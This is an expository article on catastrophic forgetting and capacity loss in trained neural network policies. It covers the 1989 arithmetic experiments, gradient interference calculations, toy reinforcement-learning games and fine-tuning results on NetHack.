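# Catastrophic forgetting and limited capacity as causes of failure in trained neural network policies

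## Why a trained policy can fail in a situation it was trained on

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of skill in a neural network after it trains on something else. Limited capacity means that the network lacks the room to hold a skill or has lost the ability to learn one. Either can produce unfamiliar behaviour, in which the network acts in a situation from its training as if the situation were new. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in networks of about a hundred units, and researchers in 2026 still study it in language models and robots.

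In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through connected rooms full of hazards. Suppose an agent learns early in training to cross a room where a skull rolls along the floor. It later finds another route that scores more and spends the next hundred million frames elsewhere. When someone puts it back in the skull room, it walks into the skull.

### What a training step changes

The agent's policy is a network that maps a situation, here a game screen, to probabilities over actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A language model is also a policy, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the response. Many game agents, including those in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), derive their policy indirectly. Their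 network estimates a value function, which is the total future reward to expect after each possible action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

What the network computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. Training picks some examples, measures with a single number (the loss) how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. This is a gradient step:

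θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss along each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the slope along one weight is 2 and η is 0.1, the step lowers that weight by 0.2.

The network uses the same weights in every situation, but the loss covers only the examples in the current batch. A step that improves the agent's timing on a ladder three rooms away also changes weights that the network uses to respond to the skull, and the loss does not measure whether that response got worse. Interference is a change in the response to one situation caused by an update made for another. It can be harmless or even helpful. Forgetting becomes catastrophic when interference during later training removes a large part of a skill.

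### Where the training data come from

Two methods account for most of the later training of language models, and they differ first of all in who writes the examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model supply the answers and the network learns to reproduce them. In on-policy reinforcement learning the current policy produces its own answers and a reward grades them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

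- supervised fine-tuning: L = −E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from a fixed outside source
- on-policy reinforcement learning: L = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π itself

E is the average over prompts and answers. The advantage A is an answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so a poor answer usually gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Supervised fine-tuning does not penalize bad answers in this way. It can also raise the probability of an answer that the policy almost never gave before, whereas reward training can only reweight answers that the policy already produces occasionally.

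*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's current policy determines which states and learning signals it encounters. Once the agent prefers its new route, its fresh experience no longer includes the skull room, so training on that experience can't correct the agent's errors there. The Atari agents of Fedus and colleagues reduce this problem with a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws at random. The data still come from the agent's own play, but some come from earlier versions of its policy.

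To state how far a policy has moved, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For an old policy p and a new policy q in the same situation,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. Say the old policy, facing the skull, jumps with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. If the new policy does each half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the new policy jumps only one time in a hundred, it rises to about 3.8. Identical policies give zero. The order matters: with p and q exchanged, the same two comparisons give 0.51 and 2.2. The first form grows very large when the new policy has almost abandoned something that the old one did often.

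Chen and colleagues show that supervised training and reward training both minimise a KL divergence to a target policy π*, but in opposite directions. The supervised loss equals KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant, where π* is the source of the example answers. Reward training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. With this penalty, the best attainable policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r/β), which is the starting policy shifted towards answers with a high reward r. This policy is the target π*, and maximising the reward objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*). The supervised loss therefore penalises the policy most for missing answers that the target gives, while the reward objective penalises it most for giving answers that the target avoids.

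A divergence between a policy and its earlier version is always measured on particular situations or averaged over a set of them. The policy can therefore change very little on the measured prompts and still change a lot on others.

### The arithmetic experiments of 1989

In the standard demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on simple addition in 1989. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with each layer fully connected to the next, for a total of 2,600 connections. Every sum used these same connections, and each digit of a problem switched on three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 had two units in common.

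McCloskey and Cohen's network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) without error, then trained only on the 17 "twos" facts. After one pass through the twos, it got 57% of the ones right, and after two passes, 30%. According to French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), its accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen compared this with an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues. Their memory of the first list faded fairly gradually.

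As a control, McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems instead of teaching them in blocks, and the same network learned every sum of two digits from 1 to 9. So its 2,600 connections had more than enough capacity for the ones and the twos together, and the order of training caused the forgetting. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned information in networks that studied items one after another for a recognition test.

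Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment without the overlapping problems and confirmed the collapse. The network's score on the ones fell from 16 out of 16 to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They doubted that the network had really lost the ones, so they retrained it on the ones mixed with the "threes", which it had never seen. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes, but it did about as well on the threes. The better evidence of surviving memory is that over 25 passes it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. Some memory of the ones had therefore survived training on the twos, though less than the rise to 97.5% suggests. French adds that later work found forgetting that was not this shallow.

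### Four histories behind one failure

An observer sees only that the agent dies in the skull room. At least four different training histories could explain this, and each calls for a different fix.

Later updates may have *erased* the skill by changing the relevant weights so much that nothing specific to the room remains. The agent would then have to relearn the skill from scratch.

The skill may be *hidden*, meaning that the weights still hold it but the situation no longer triggers it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a language model's accuracy on its first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps on a second task. The researchers then trained the model for one pass on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half recovered, which could not have happened if training on the second task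 had erased the knowledge.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network recovered some forgotten facts without being shown any old data. The network learned two sets of invented biographies and then trained on new people whose attributes, such as home towns, came from the same pool of answers as the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then declined slowly and did not recover. Some of the first set was therefore only hidden at first and some was eventually erased, but a single accuracy score from the lowest point of the collapse could not have distinguished the two.

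An agent can also fail to use a skill it has learned because it cannot tell that the situation requires it. Meinert and colleagues discuss this problem, citing work by Kessler and others in which the same observation requires incompatible actions under different objectives. For example, an agent might need to jump over a skull on the way to a key, but turn back at the skull once it holds the key. If the screen looks the same both times, a wrong choice does not show that the agent lacks either response.

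A policy can also fail because the network *never stored* the skill. In that case, the agent visited the skull room in training, and perhaps crossed it a few times by luck, but the network never settled on a reliable response. The network may have been too small to learn everything training required. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of only 6 million parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of English and Spanish text. It could not become good at both languages at once, and adding more Spanish to the mix made its English worse. Alternatively, the network may have had enough capacity but lost the ability to learn.

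Finally, the agent may never have entered the room during training. Strictly, the situation is then new to the agent, but it is easy to mistake for one it was trained on. A developer who sees *Montezuma's Revenge* on the list of training games may assume that the agent has been in every room, when its policy kept it out of most of them.

The right records can quickly rule out some of these explanations. Fedus and colleagues' agent got stuck in *Montezuma's Revenge* at a score of about 6,600. Its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so it had encountered the later situations. Neither a larger network nor longer training got it past 6,600, which counts against limited capacity alone as the cause. The researchers attributed the plateau to interference between parts of the game.

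### Stability and plasticity

Using the same weights for all inputs makes forgetting possible, but it also makes networks useful, because what a network learns from one skull can carry over to the next. French considers this sharing the root of the difficulty, which he places within the older stability–plasticity problem of how to build a system that responds to new input without being radically disrupted by it.

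It is easy to build an agent that only retains old skills or only learns new ones. An agent that stops updating its weights will never forget the skull room, but it can't learn another room either. Meinert and colleagues note that replaying all past experience, or keeping a separate model for every task, also makes an agent look stable, but requires storage, model size or computation to grow without limit.

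Researchers disagree about how unavoidable this trade-off is. Marek and colleagues argue that a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones if its training includes a signal to preserve old outputs and it has spare capacity. They trained a small language model on four tasks in turn (addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000). With ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks generated by a frozen copy of the model, the forgetting disappeared.

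Meinert and colleagues report a contrasting result by Anand and Precup from reinforcement learning with a plain table, which has no shared weights to cause the problem. When conditions change, the agent must either overwrite an old estimate to track the new conditions or keep it and be wrong for now. The two findings are compatible because they differ in whether the old and new lessons conflict. Sorting digits does not contradict adding them, and there the trade-off looks like a product of the training method. But if the game's designers reverse the skull's direction, one estimate cannot be right for both versions, however much capacity the agent has, unless it can tell which version it is playing.

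### Two meanings of "capacity"

The word "capacity" has two meanings in this literature, and authors do not always say which they intend. Marek and colleagues use it to mean how much information a network of a given size can store, typically 2 to 4 bits per parameter in modern language models. This storage capacity depends on the network's size and design, and training can fill it but does not shrink it.

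*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) uses "capacity" to mean the ability to learn, or how closely a network can fit a new set of targets within a limited amount of further training from its present weights. This ability can decline during training, and the paper calls the decline capacity loss. Many other researchers call it loss of plasticity. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses both words in one sentence, defining loss of plasticity as a falling "capacity to learn new information".

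Two networks can have the same size and current behaviour but differ in how easily they learn something new. In an example from Lyle and colleagues, both networks output zero for every input. In one, the weights of the last layer happen to be zero, while in the other, the internal units have all become stuck at zero. The first will adapt to new targets much more easily.

The confusion can lead people to choose the wrong fix. Someone who reads that an agent "lacks capacity" may double the size of the network, which makes sense if the network is full. But if the agent's units are stuck, a fresh network of the original size might have learned the skull room without trouble. The arithmetic network of 1989 had neither problem, since it had room for all the sums and learned the twos readily while forgetting the ones.

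## How learning one situation changes the response to another

A short calculation shows that a gradient step taken to learn one situation, such as the twos, can help or harm another, such as the ones, depending on the angle between their gradients.

### The inner product of two gradients

Take two situations, A and B, with losses L_A and L_B, and write g_A and g_B for the gradients of those losses at the current weights. A step on A alone changes the weights by −η g_A. If the step is small, the change in B's loss is roughly its slope along each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights:

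ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. For example, if a network has two weights, with g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, −3), the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step on A with η = 0.1 raises B's loss by about 0.1. The change in the first weight lowers B's loss by about 0.2, and the change in the second raises it by about 0.3.

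A negative product means that practice on A harms B, and a positive one means that it improves B. The formula is symmetric, so if a step on A harms B, an equal step on B harms A just as much. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the helpful case transfer and the harmful case interference. Many training programs do not step exactly along the gradient, because they add momentum or rescale individual weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) therefore states the rule for any update direction u: the old loss changes by about −η (g_B · u).

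Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the formula on five language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, then checked which of its earlier correct answers it had lost. Among the correctly answered questions with a negative inner product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 37.9% of the first group and none of the second. The gap was wide in most of the 20 combinations of model and test, but one Llama model forgot 12.6% and 11.1% of the two groups on medical questions. Part of the effect may come from the length of the gradients rather than their angle. A question that a model answers correctly but with little confidence has a long gradient, and a small change to the parameters is enough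 to flip the answer.

The inner product is a sum with one term per weight, so it shows which weights contribute to the harm. Typically 50–75% of them did, while the rest counteracted it. In their second experiment, which provides stronger evidence than the first, Yang and colleagues froze the harmful weights and trained only the others. On MMLU, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 168 new answers and lost 188 old ones under ordinary fine-tuning. With the harmful weights frozen, it learned the same number and lost none. The method requires the old questions during training to compute their gradients.

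The formula breaks down for a skill that the network has learned perfectly. B's loss is then at its minimum, g_B is zero, and the predicted change is zero whatever happens to the weights. The harm comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula ignores. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the missing term as

½ Δᵀ Σ Δ

where Δ is the total change in the weights and Σ records which feature directions the old task uses. For a model whose output is a weighted sum of features, with a squared-error loss, this is half the average squared change in the model's output on the old task. If an update shifts the output by 0.2 in half of the old situations and leaves the others alone, the loss rises by ½ × ½ × 0.04 = 0.01. An update twice as large raises it by 0.04. A long run of training on A can therefore ruin a skill that the first few steps barely touched.

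### A policy with two weights

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, built a game small enough to follow every step of this process. In AppleRetrieval, an agent starts at home, walks right along a line to fetch an apple, and then walks left to bring it back. Each step in the correct direction earns 1 and each step in the wrong direction costs 1. The agent sees a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. Its policy has two weights, w and b:

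probability of moving right = σ(w·o + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The quantity inside the brackets is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and large negative values mean the agent almost always moves left.

Suppose the agent first learns only the way back, then trains only on the way out, with c = 0.5. We calculated the numbers that follow using the paper's model; the paper does not report them.

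1. On the way back the logit is 0.5w + b, so every training step moves (w, b) along the line through (0.5, 1). Starting from zero, training continues until the logit is −3.75, where the agent wrongly moves right 2.3% of the time. This gives w = −1.5 and b = −3.
2. On the way out the observation is −0.5, and the same weights give a logit of 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. The agent moves right only 9.5% of the time, so it seldom gets to the apple.
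3. Training on the way out moves (w, b) along (−0.5, 1). Each unit in that direction adds 1.25 to the logit on the way out. To raise it from −2.25 to 2.25, where the agent moves right 90% of the time, takes 3.6 units. The weights become w = −3.3 and b = 0.6.
4. Back on the return journey, the logit is now −1.65 + 0.6 = −1.05. The agent wrongly moves right 26% of the time.

The same steps with other values of c give very different results:

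| c | Cosine between (c, 1) and (−c, 1) | (w, b) after learning the way back | (w, b) after learning the way out | Wrong moves on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | (−0.37, −3.71) | (−0.96, 2.15) | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | (−1.5, −3) | (−3.3, 0.6) | 26% |
| 1 | 0 | (−1.88, −1.88) | (−3, −0.75) | 2.3% |

The weight b affects both journeys in the same way, while w affects them in opposite ways. When c is 0.1, the observation is too weak for w to matter much, so the first lesson changes almost only b, and the second lesson reverses that change. Wołczyk and colleagues give this explanation, and they found the same pattern when they trained an agent on the game with a standard reward-training algorithm. Smaller values of c led to more forgetting and fewer completed trips. Forgetting also grew with the distance to the apple, because the agent rarely got that far and so had little practice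 at returning.

The inner product of the two loss gradients in this game is

−(1 − p_out) × p_back × (1 − c²)

where p_out and p_back are the probabilities of moving right on each journey. The last factor measures how similarly the network treats the two observations, and the others measure how wrong it still is on each. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) separates these two parts for networks in general, and reports that the similarity stays fairly stable during training while the part that supplies the push evolves. In AppleRetrieval the push starts small, because p_back is only 2.3%. With c = 0.1, by the time the agent errs half the time on the way back, a step of the same size does about ten times as much harm as the first one did.

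Further training does not always repair the damage. Another example in the same paper has two states and a single weight θ. The agent moves from the first state to the second with probability θ and, once there, stays with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. Arriving and staying each give a reward of 1, and returning to the first state gives −1. At θ = 0 the agent would always stay in the second state but never reaches it, while at θ = 1 it always reaches it and stays, for a total discounted reward of 10. Fine-tuning from θ = 0 raises θ, which makes the agent less likely to stay, and stops at θ = 0.11 with a reward of 2.22. Any small change from there lowers the reward, so gradient training never reaches the far better policy at θ = 1.

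### Why shuffled data mostly prevents lasting damage

If an AppleRetrieval agent with c = 0.1 practises both journeys equally from the start, it learns both. A step for the way out moves (w, b) along (−0.1, 1), and a step for the way back moves it along (−0.1, −1), so over each pair of steps the changes to b cancel and the changes to w add up. At w = −37.5 and b = 0, the agent errs 2.3% of the time in each direction. Two weights are therefore enough for both skills, but training on the journeys in sequence never moved w beyond −0.96.

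Something similar happens in large networks. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) points out that the gradient of a combined loss is the sum of the gradients for each task, and that training in sequence omits the old task's gradient. Shuffled training still includes steps that worsen performance in other situations, but this raises the loss in those situations, which usually makes their gradients larger, so the network gets a stronger correction when they next come up. Sequential training lacks this correction because it doesn't return to the old situations.

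Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved how much the order of tasks can matter for a linear model that trains on each task until it makes no errors. They assume that some single set of weights solves every task, and they scale the loss so that a model with all its weights at zero scores at most 1. If each task comes only once, there are sequences after which the average loss on all the tasks seen approaches 1, so the model has forgotten nearly everything. The main protection against this is repeating old tasks. If tasks are drawn at random repeatedly, the expected loss after k rounds is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of dimensions that a task's data occupy. With d − r = 10, for instance, the expected loss is at most 0.01 after 9,000 rounds. Repeating the tasks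 in a fixed cycle also drives forgetting towards zero, though with a weaker guarantee.

Replay artificially reintroduces earlier examples during training. Riemer and colleagues fill a limited memory so that every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it, then mix random draws from the memory with each new example. The more representative the memory is, the closer this comes to training the network on a shuffled version of its whole history.

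Shuffling protects rare situations less well than common ones. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added examples of an artificial comparison task to the training text of language models. Some runs had one example in every batch and others had 100 examples in every hundredth batch, keeping the total the same. The longer the gap between examples, the worse the models learned the task. In small models, updates for common material undid almost all progress on the rare task before its next examples arrived. An agent whose replay buffer holds very few frames of the skull room could repeatedly lose what it learns about that room in the same way, even if the buffer is well shuffled.

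### Overlap and the number of dimensions

Interference also depends on a network's capacity. If each skill moves the weights along one random direction in a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine between two skills' directions averages 1/d. When the first axis is aligned with one skill's direction, the squared cosine is the square of the first coordinate of the other skill's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same mean because the direction is random, so each averages 1/d.

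In two dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 0.5, so two random skills overlap heavily. In 100 dimensions it is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.1, and in 10,000 dimensions the typical cosine is 0.01. However, small overlaps accumulate. If a network in 100 dimensions learns 100 more skills with steps of equal size, some steps improve the old skill and others degrade it. The net effect is typically √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is as large as the step that taught the old skill. In 10,000 dimensions, the net effect of 100 more skills is about 0.1.

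Storage capacity and forgetting are therefore connected, because training on one skill disturbs the others more when they all have to fit into fewer dimensions. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of ordinary text and those of the rare task in a group of neurons that handled the task. The average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with a billion.

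The main weakness of this picture is that real gradients are not random. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examined the gradient of a new task just before training on it, in three kinds of network including the language model GPT-2. The gradient was concentrated in certain directions of the weight matrices inherited from earlier tasks, where its energy was 2.2 to 8.9 times the average. New lessons thus share far fewer directions than the number of weights suggests, and d should count only the directions that training actually uses. In a network with a billion weights, the typical cosine may therefore be larger than 1/√1,000,000,000.

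The random picture also accounts only for harmful overlap, but when the gradients of two skills have a positive inner product, training on one helps the other. Even when the gradients are perpendicular, a long run of training on one skill can still harm the other because of the curvature term.

### Which pairs of tasks interfere most

It seems natural that similar tasks should interfere least, or else that they should interfere most because they use the same weights. In several models the worst case lies in between. Evron and colleagues show why with two tasks whose data point in directions separated by an angle θ. After learning the first task, the model trains on the second until it makes no errors. The resulting loss on the first task is at most

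sin²θ × cos²θ

The sine measures how much training on the second task still has to change after the model has learned the first, and the cosine measures how much of that change affects the first task's output. The loss is small when the tasks are nearly identical, because little has to change, and when they are nearly perpendicular, because even a large change barely affects the first task's output. It is only 0.03 at 10° or 80°, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 45°, where both factors are substantial.

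If the model alternates between the two tasks for ten rounds, the angle between tasks that produces the most forgetting falls to about 13°, because alternating between nearly aligned tasks reduces the error only slowly. Little forgetting remains by then, with a loss of at most 0.02.

This result does not cover AppleRetrieval, where the most similar observations caused the most forgetting. Evron and colleagues assume that weights with a total length of at most 1 solve both tasks. In AppleRetrieval with c = 0.1, the agent sees nearly the same thing on both journeys but has to do the opposite, which requires a weight as large as −37.5. Interference between tasks with similar inputs is mild unless the tasks call for different responses, in which case it is severe.

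Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same pattern in small nonlinear networks. They used two fixed "teacher" networks to generate the correct answers for two tasks, and trained a "student" network on one task and then the other. The student had two hidden units and each teacher had one, so the student had enough capacity for both tasks. It also had a separate output layer for each task, so only changes to the shared first layer could cause forgetting. The student forgot most when the teachers' first-layer weights were moderately correlated. The researchers suggest that a student can use a separate hidden unit for each of two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating teachers that partly overlap. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) develops this into a trade-off between reusing a unit that already does something close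 to what the new task needs and using an idle one. At intermediate similarity, even mixing in old examples could work worse than starting with a new network.

Two tasks can be similar in the features they use and in how the network combines those features, called the readout. For example, sorting handwritten digits into odd and even can use the same image features as sorting them into high and low, but the two tasks need different readouts. Lee and colleagues varied these two kinds of similarity separately and found that, for a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. Tasks with identical features and identical readouts caused the least forgetting in the long run, but not the smallest temporary loss.

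Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, add the amount of spare room to this analysis. Overparameterisation means having more weights than the data require. In their linear model, the second task is a copy of the first in which a random rotation scrambles a fraction α of the dimensions, so α = 0 means identical tasks and α = 1 means that nothing lines up. On a scale where 1 is the error of a model that has learned nothing, the worst-case forgetting has two simple limits:

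- with far more weights than the data require: α²(1 − α)²
- with no spare weights: 2α

With ample room, forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when the tasks are half-scrambled and vanishes when they are completely scrambled. With no room, forgetting rises steadily with scrambling, and after a completely scrambled second task the model does twice as badly on the first task as it would have with no training. The 1/d argument explains the difference. In a large space, a random rotation turns the data almost perpendicular to their original direction, which causes almost no forgetting. In two dimensions, it turns them by about 45° on average, the worst angle in the earlier analysis. For completely scrambled tasks, forgetting is about 0.88 if the data fill half of the available dimensions, but only 0.01 if they fill one in a hundred.

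Goldfarb and colleagues checked the prediction on networks that recognise handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels inside a central square. A network with 400 units per layer forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less when they shuffled the whole image. With 20 units per layer, this peak flattened, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it. These results match the prediction only approximately, because spare dimensions in a linear model are not the same as extra units in a network, and tasks seldom differ as cleanly as they do when pixels are shuffled.

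## Skills lost before fine-tuning reaches them

Because of where it started, the AppleRetrieval agent could not practise the way back until it had learned the way out. Many tasks share this order. For example, a player who keeps dying on the first level of a game gets no practice on the third. If an agent already has a skill for the later part of such a task, fine-tuning can destroy that skill before the agent can use it.

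Wołczyk and colleagues gave the first clear statement of this problem in 2024 and named it forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. They divide the situations in a task into CLOSE, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only by getting through CLOSE. The agent begins fine-tuning with a policy that works well in FAR, but for a long time nearly all its experience comes from CLOSE. Training on that experience interferes with the policy's behavior in FAR, and the agent gets too little experience there to correct it. By the time the agent reaches FAR, it has lost the skills it had there.

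A game-playing agent cannot sample all of its new task from the start of fine-tuning, and it can lose a skill that the task requires. Researchers in supervised learning had usually assumed that forgetting matters only to people who still need the old task. Someone who fine-tunes an image classifier on birds can show it shuffled pictures of every species from the first batch, and may not care whether it still recognises cars.

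### State coverage gap and imperfect cloning gap

In a *state coverage gap*, the old policy performs well in the states reached later in the new task (FAR) but never learned the ones that come first (CLOSE). In an experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, a simulated robot could already pick up and move an object, but its new task required it to open a drawer first. The robot forgot how to handle the object before it learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn.

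In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the pre-trained policy is decent everywhere because it imitates a capable expert, but it makes small errors that add up. Suppose that reaching the second level of a game takes 50 decisions and that one mistake ends the attempt. An imitator that gets each decision right 95% of the time reaches the second level in only 8% of its attempts, so that level rarely appears in its fine-tuning data. While fine-tuning corrects the policy's errors on the first level, it can ruin its performance on the second. A slight change in the rewards between pre-training and fine-tuning can have the same effect.

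An imitator may also take some of the expert's actions only very rarely. According to *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), an imitator that is ten times less likely than the expert to take a useful action needs about ten times as many samples to try it. If the agent must take that action to reach FAR, its policy for FAR has that much longer to decay.

### A trap with a single weight

The two-state agent described earlier has a state coverage gap, and a short calculation shows why it gets stuck. As before, θ is its probability of moving to the second state, and f = 2|θ − 0.5| is its probability of staying there. Waiting in the first state earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the values of the two states satisfy

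V₀ = θ(1 + 0.9V₁) + (1 − θ)(0.9V₀)

V₁ = f(1 + 0.9V₁) + (1 − f)(−1 + 0.9V₀)

For θ below 0.5, f equals 1 − 2θ, and solving the two equations gives

V₀ = 10(θ − 1.8θ²) / (0.1 + 2.7θ)

At the old policy, θ = 0, the slope is 100, so gradient training raises θ quickly. Setting the slope to zero gives 4.86θ² + 0.36θ − 0.1 = 0, whose positive solution is θ = 1/9, with a value of 2.22. At this point the agent moves to the second state 11% of the time and stays there only 78% of the time. Raising θ further brings the agent to the second state more often, but the value drops because the agent also leaves more often. The value falls to 0.34 at θ = 0.5 before rising to its maximum at the best policy, θ = 1.

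If staying had its own weight, which kept f at 1, the value would be 10θ/(0.1 + 0.9θ), which rises from 0 to 10 without ever falling. The valley therefore comes entirely from interference. A penalty for changing f could not fix the original agent's problem, because one weight controls both decisions. Protecting an old skill works only if the network has enough weights to change the early response without changing the late one.

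Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate the imperfect cloning gap with a second version of the game, in which waiting in the first state gives a reward of 0.99 and f depends on θ differently. The best policy is again θ = 1, with a value of 10, but if an imitator misses it by 0.05, gradient training lowers θ to 0.08. The agent has then almost stopped making a move that the expert always made, even though the policy's value is still 9.93. The formulas are correct in the paper's figure captions, but the appendix text swaps the two versions.

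### Four ways to protect an old skill

If forgetting causes the failure, then a method that prevents forgetting should remove it. Wołczyk and colleagues tried four such methods. Three of them add a penalty to the ordinary reward-training loss. With π* for the old policy, θ* for its weights, and π and θ for the current ones, the penalties are:

- elastic weight consolidation (EWC): Σ Fᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)², summed over the weights
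- behavioural cloning: the average of KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s)) over stored situations s from pre-training
- kickstarting: the average of KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s)) over situations s that the current policy reaches

EWC keeps weights near their old values by adding a penalty to the loss when they move. The penalty for weight i is scaled by Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix that measures how strongly the old policy's action probabilities depend on that weight. Shifting a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if F is 10, but only 0.001 if F is 0.1. EWC needs no old data during fine-tuning and adds less computation than the other methods. However, it treats every weight separately and measures importance only at the old weights, so the penalty reflects changes in the policy's behaviour less accurately as the weights move away.

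Behavioural cloning lets the weights move freely as long as the outputs stay the same in the stored situations. The term also covers training a new policy to imitate an expert's recorded actions, which is how many old policies arise. Kickstarting uses the same divergence but measures it in the situations the agent currently visits. It is therefore useful when the old data are gone, but it protects a late skill only once the agent reaches the situations where that skill is used. Until then, in a state coverage gap, it also does harm by pulling the agent towards the old policy's responses in CLOSE, where that policy never trained.

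The fourth method, episodic memory, keeps old experience permanently in the replay buffer instead of adding a penalty, so the ordinary loss covers both old and new situations. It works only with algorithms that can learn from data produced by an earlier policy, which rules out the on-policy algorithms that Wołczyk and colleagues used for their two video games.

### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

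NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so an agent has to learn general strategies and can't memorise a route. Wołczyk and colleagues started from the best neural policy then available, which had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based bot. The policy scored about 5,200 but, unlike AutoAscend, it rarely left the first dungeon level. This is an imperfect cloning gap, with the first level as CLOSE and the deeper levels as FAR. The researchers fine-tuned the policy to maximise the game score and then played 1,000 games with each final agent:

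| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent with an eighth of its starting score, slightly below that of a network never trained on AutoAscend's play. EWC slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Kickstarting doubled the previous record for neural networks. Kickstarting suits this game because the old policy already imitated the expert fairly well on the first level, so its behavior there was worth keeping. The comparison is flawed because only the plain run included an entropy bonus, a reward for varied actions that could itself have degraded the policy.

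To measure the late skills directly, the researchers let AutoAscend play up to a particular level, saved the game, and had their agents continue from there. They prepared 200 saved games each for dungeon level 4 and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that brings no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning consistently improved the agent's score, while EWC helped only for a time. In Sokoban, kickstarting did not preserve the skill well because the agent's own games contained no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning did better because the stored AutoAscend games it used included the puzzle throughout.

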